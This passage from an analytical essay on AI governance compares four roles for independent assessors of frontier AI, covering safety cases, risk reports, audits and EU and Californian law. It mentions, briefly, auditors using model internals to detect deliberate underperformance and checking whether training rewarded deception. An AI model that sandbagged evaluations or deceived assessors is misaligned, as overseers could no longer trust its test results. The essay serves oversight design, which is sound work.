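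The auditor would have no direct power to stop a model, but if a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would assume the worst about the missing information, as financial auditors sometimes do. This would improve on METR's assessment of four developers, from which any company could have withdrawn without readers knowing. Several of the proposal's authors work for organisations that assess AI developers, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would benefit from demand for audits. These organisations also have most of the relevant experience, so a proposal written without them would probably be less realistic.

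### Following a system from design to retirement

Feakins and colleagues want the safety case to begin with the first design decisions and continue until the developer retires the system. They write mainly about the safety case itself, but their proposal implies a different job for the assessor, who would see decisions while the developer could still change them.

One of their examples is a new model architecture that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to read. An assessor involved from the start would see this loss recorded in the hazard log and could ask, before training began, what would replace the lost monitoring.

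The York group also wants assessors to look at how the organisation works. They criticise Hilton and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute for implying that arguments about organisational culture matter only for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues argue that a system's safety may depend more on a well-run organisation as the system becomes more capable and opaque. This is persuasive because staff who can't predict a model's behaviour have to notice trouble early and report it.

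The objection to separate safety cases for stages such as pretraining is less persuasive. The concern is that splitting up the argument would hide interactions between the stages. But long before there is a finished model to assess, someone has to decide whether pretraining may start. Nuclear practice suggests a compromise, in which the developer maintains one safety case and the assessor gives a verdict on it at each hold point.

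Under this proposal, the developer would still decide whether to accept the residual risk. Long involvement could also make an assessor reluctant to criticise decisions they had watched the company make. The rail rule against suggesting solutions would reduce this problem.

### Borrowing the name without the methods

The York group has a more general complaint about AI safety cases. They reconstruct the reasoning behind them roughly as follows.

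1. Safety-critical industries use safety cases.
2. These industries have useful techniques that can be adapted to frontier AI.
3. AI developers should therefore use safety cases.

Feakins and colleagues argue that if developers adopt none of the relevant techniques, the second premise no longer supports the conclusion. Only a set of evidence presented at deployment remains, and it should have a different name.

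The first premise is true, but it shows only that these industries use safety cases, not that safety cases work. The Nimrod aircraft had one and still caught fire. Buhl and colleagues report little empirical evidence that safety cases are effective, although most practitioners believe in them. One of the papers they cite for this is by Habli, a member of the York group.

The second premise is partly true. AI developers can keep a hazard log, define the system's boundary and check whether two safeguards could fail from the same cause, but they cannot calculate most failure rates the way reactor engineers do. The York group itself expects many quantitative methods to be difficult to apply to frontier AI, and doubts that mathematical proof of correctness will work for large general-purpose networks.

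The York group's condition applies only if developers borrow nothing, but the group reports that every AI safety case paper it surveyed draws on established methods or literature in some form. Its evidence supports a milder criticism, that most of these papers concentrate on tests of a finished model and neglect the decisions that produced it. This criticism is only partly fair to Buhl and colleagues, who recommend starting the safety case while planning a training run and updating it after deployment.

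Safety cases also have benefits that don't depend on their use in other industries. Buhl and colleagues argue that writing one exposes hidden assumptions and lets developers choose methods that suit a fast-changing technology.

The York group is right that the term "safety case" can mislead, because of its reputation in other industries. A board member who hears that a model has a safety case may assume that years of work went into it, as with a reactor's, when the document is 20 pages of capability tests. Developers should use the term only if they have at least described the system, searched for hazards and explained how the evidence addresses them.

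### Does a safety case turn researchers into advocates?

Greenblatt (2025), in *Focus transparency on risk reports not safety cases*, has the opposite worry, that companies will write safety cases and think less clearly as a result. Researchers who have to argue that a model is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. Greenblatt expects this pressure to be strong because a company would very likely go ahead even if it could not make a good case, and would still want to look responsible.

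Greenblatt would rather have companies publish risk reports that collect the strongest evidence on both sides. These reports would describe incidents, broken commitments, the views of relevant employees and any risks the evidence could not rule out. They might not give an overall verdict. Greenblatt argues that because people disagree so much about AI risk, good evidence would be more useful to them than a company's conclusion.

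Greenblatt also considers a serious counterargument. Developers control most of the evidence and can avoid looking for unfavorable results. A lack of evidence seems to justify continuing if the public asks whether anyone has proved the model dangerous, but stopping if the public asks whether the company has shown it to be safe.

Greenblatt agrees that the burden of proof belongs with developers, but predicts that they would respond with bad safety cases and that pointing out the flaws would not be enough to make anyone act. The proposed compromise is for developers to include a safety case in the risk report, where others can criticise it, and to say when they can no longer argue convincingly for a high degree of safety.

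Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case already gathers evidence about risk throughout development. In their view, Greenblatt is describing "paper safety", the box-ticking that the Nimrod inquiry condemned. This is a good defence of how engineers should write safety cases. But it doesn't address a prediction about what companies under commercial pressure will write, and the Nimrod's safety case makes that prediction quite plausible.

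Changing the format does not remove the pressure either. Anthropic's staff survey, with its one-sided follow-up, appeared in a risk report, and Greenblatt acknowledges that risk reports could also play down concerns. Who writes and checks the document probably matters more than what it is called.

In Greenblatt's ideal design, an independent team with employee-level access would write the report, and the company could respond before publication. Other publicly named outside reviewers would comment on the risk and on whether the company's redactions hid important evidence. To show that they were serious, reviewing groups might put down a large deposit, collect signatures or obtain a government's backing. Their members might also agree to take no pay from AI companies for five years. However, employees may share less bad news internally if an outsider in the room could publish it.

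### The four roles and the six conditions

The table compares the roles with the six conditions that assessors in rail, nuclear power and aviation rely on. "Repaired" means that, for the question the role is meant to answer, the assessor would have roughly what assessors in those industries have.

| Condition | Reviewer of the argument, with a risk case | Compliance checker | Company auditor | Assessor from design to retirement |
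|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed design | Partly repaired: the scope says which changes need a new safety case | Partly repaired: the framework is a fixed text, but the model changes | Partly repaired: certification lapses after a material change | Partly repaired: the assessor sees each change and the reason for it |
| Hazard model | Partly repaired: opponents look for missing hazards | Untouched: the company's framework sets the list | Partly repaired: the audit covers the whole company | Partly repaired: the hazard search starts before training |
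| Traceable evidence | Partly repaired: the reviewer can trace claims to tests | Partly repaired: the reviewer can trace promises to controls | Partly repaired: logs link the tested model to the deployed one | Partly repaired: records link behaviour to training decisions |
| Enough time | Untouched, unless the developer agrees to wait | Repaired: company procedures change more slowly than models | Repaired at AAL-3, if that becomes feasible | Partly repaired: the assessor starts early, but the final tests still take time |
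| Bounded attacker | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| No goals of its own | Untouched | Untouched | Partly repaired: from AAL-2, auditors use model internals to look for deliberate underperformance | Partly repaired: the assessor can check whether training rewarded deception |

The compliance checker has enough time largely because reviewing a company's procedures is easier than assessing its models. The company might pass that review every year without anyone establishing that the models were safe.

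None of the roles includes specifying which attackers the safeguards must withstand, because an assessor cannot do this alone. The state would have to do it, as it does for nuclear plants.

The roles can also be combined. A company auditor could follow a model from its first design and commission a risk case before each major decision. This would be expensive and need many of the few qualified people, so it makes most sense for the handful of companies with the most capable models.

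### Who appoints the assessor, and does the verdict bind?

Britain's nuclear regulator charges reactor vendors for its work, but a vendor cannot replace its inspectors with more lenient ones. Letting an AI developer choose its assessor is therefore a bigger problem than having the developer pay. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor may soften its findings to keep a client even if the fee does not depend on the result. They call for progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors without making them directly dependent on the companies they audit. They also want an independent body to accredit auditors and inspect their work, like the board that has overseen the auditors of American listed companies since the Enron scandal. That body could collect fees from AI developers and assign the auditors.

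The European Commission now has the strongest formal powers of the authorities considered here. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For an evaluation, it can request access to the model through a programming interface or request the source code. It can then ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

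This gives an assessor's findings real force, because an expert appointed by the Commission does not depend on the developer's goodwill. But the developer does not need the Commission's approval to release a model. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, which is when some of the most serious incidents of 2026 occurred. The Commission's role is therefore closer to investigating a product already on sale than to licensing a reactor.

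American states have relied more on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also send California summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law does not require an independent audit. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required one every year, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

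California has nevertheless given legal weight to what a compliance checker examines, since a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is small for these companies, which by the law's definition have annual revenue above $500 million, and the threat of a penalty may encourage them to make fewer or vaguer promises. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, also relies on published frameworks and incident reports. Neither state gives an outside assessor the power to delay a release.

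Where the law does not require an outside review, the company's own rules determine whether one happens. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested one for the August 2026 risk report but had not, and METR instead reviewed two sections under voluntary arrangements. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the policy behind these reports, Anthropic's process informs the decision to release a model but does not automatically determine it. The commentary also recommends that each report list the risks Anthropic left out and explain why, so that an outside reviewer could challenge the omissions.

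Brundage and colleagues propose that public bodies require audits when they buy frontier AI, with stricter requirements for uses such as health and defence. A company that failed its audit would lose a valuable customer, so audits would matter more even without a licensing system. But the requirement would put little pressure on a developer that kept its most capable model for its own research and had no plans to sell it.
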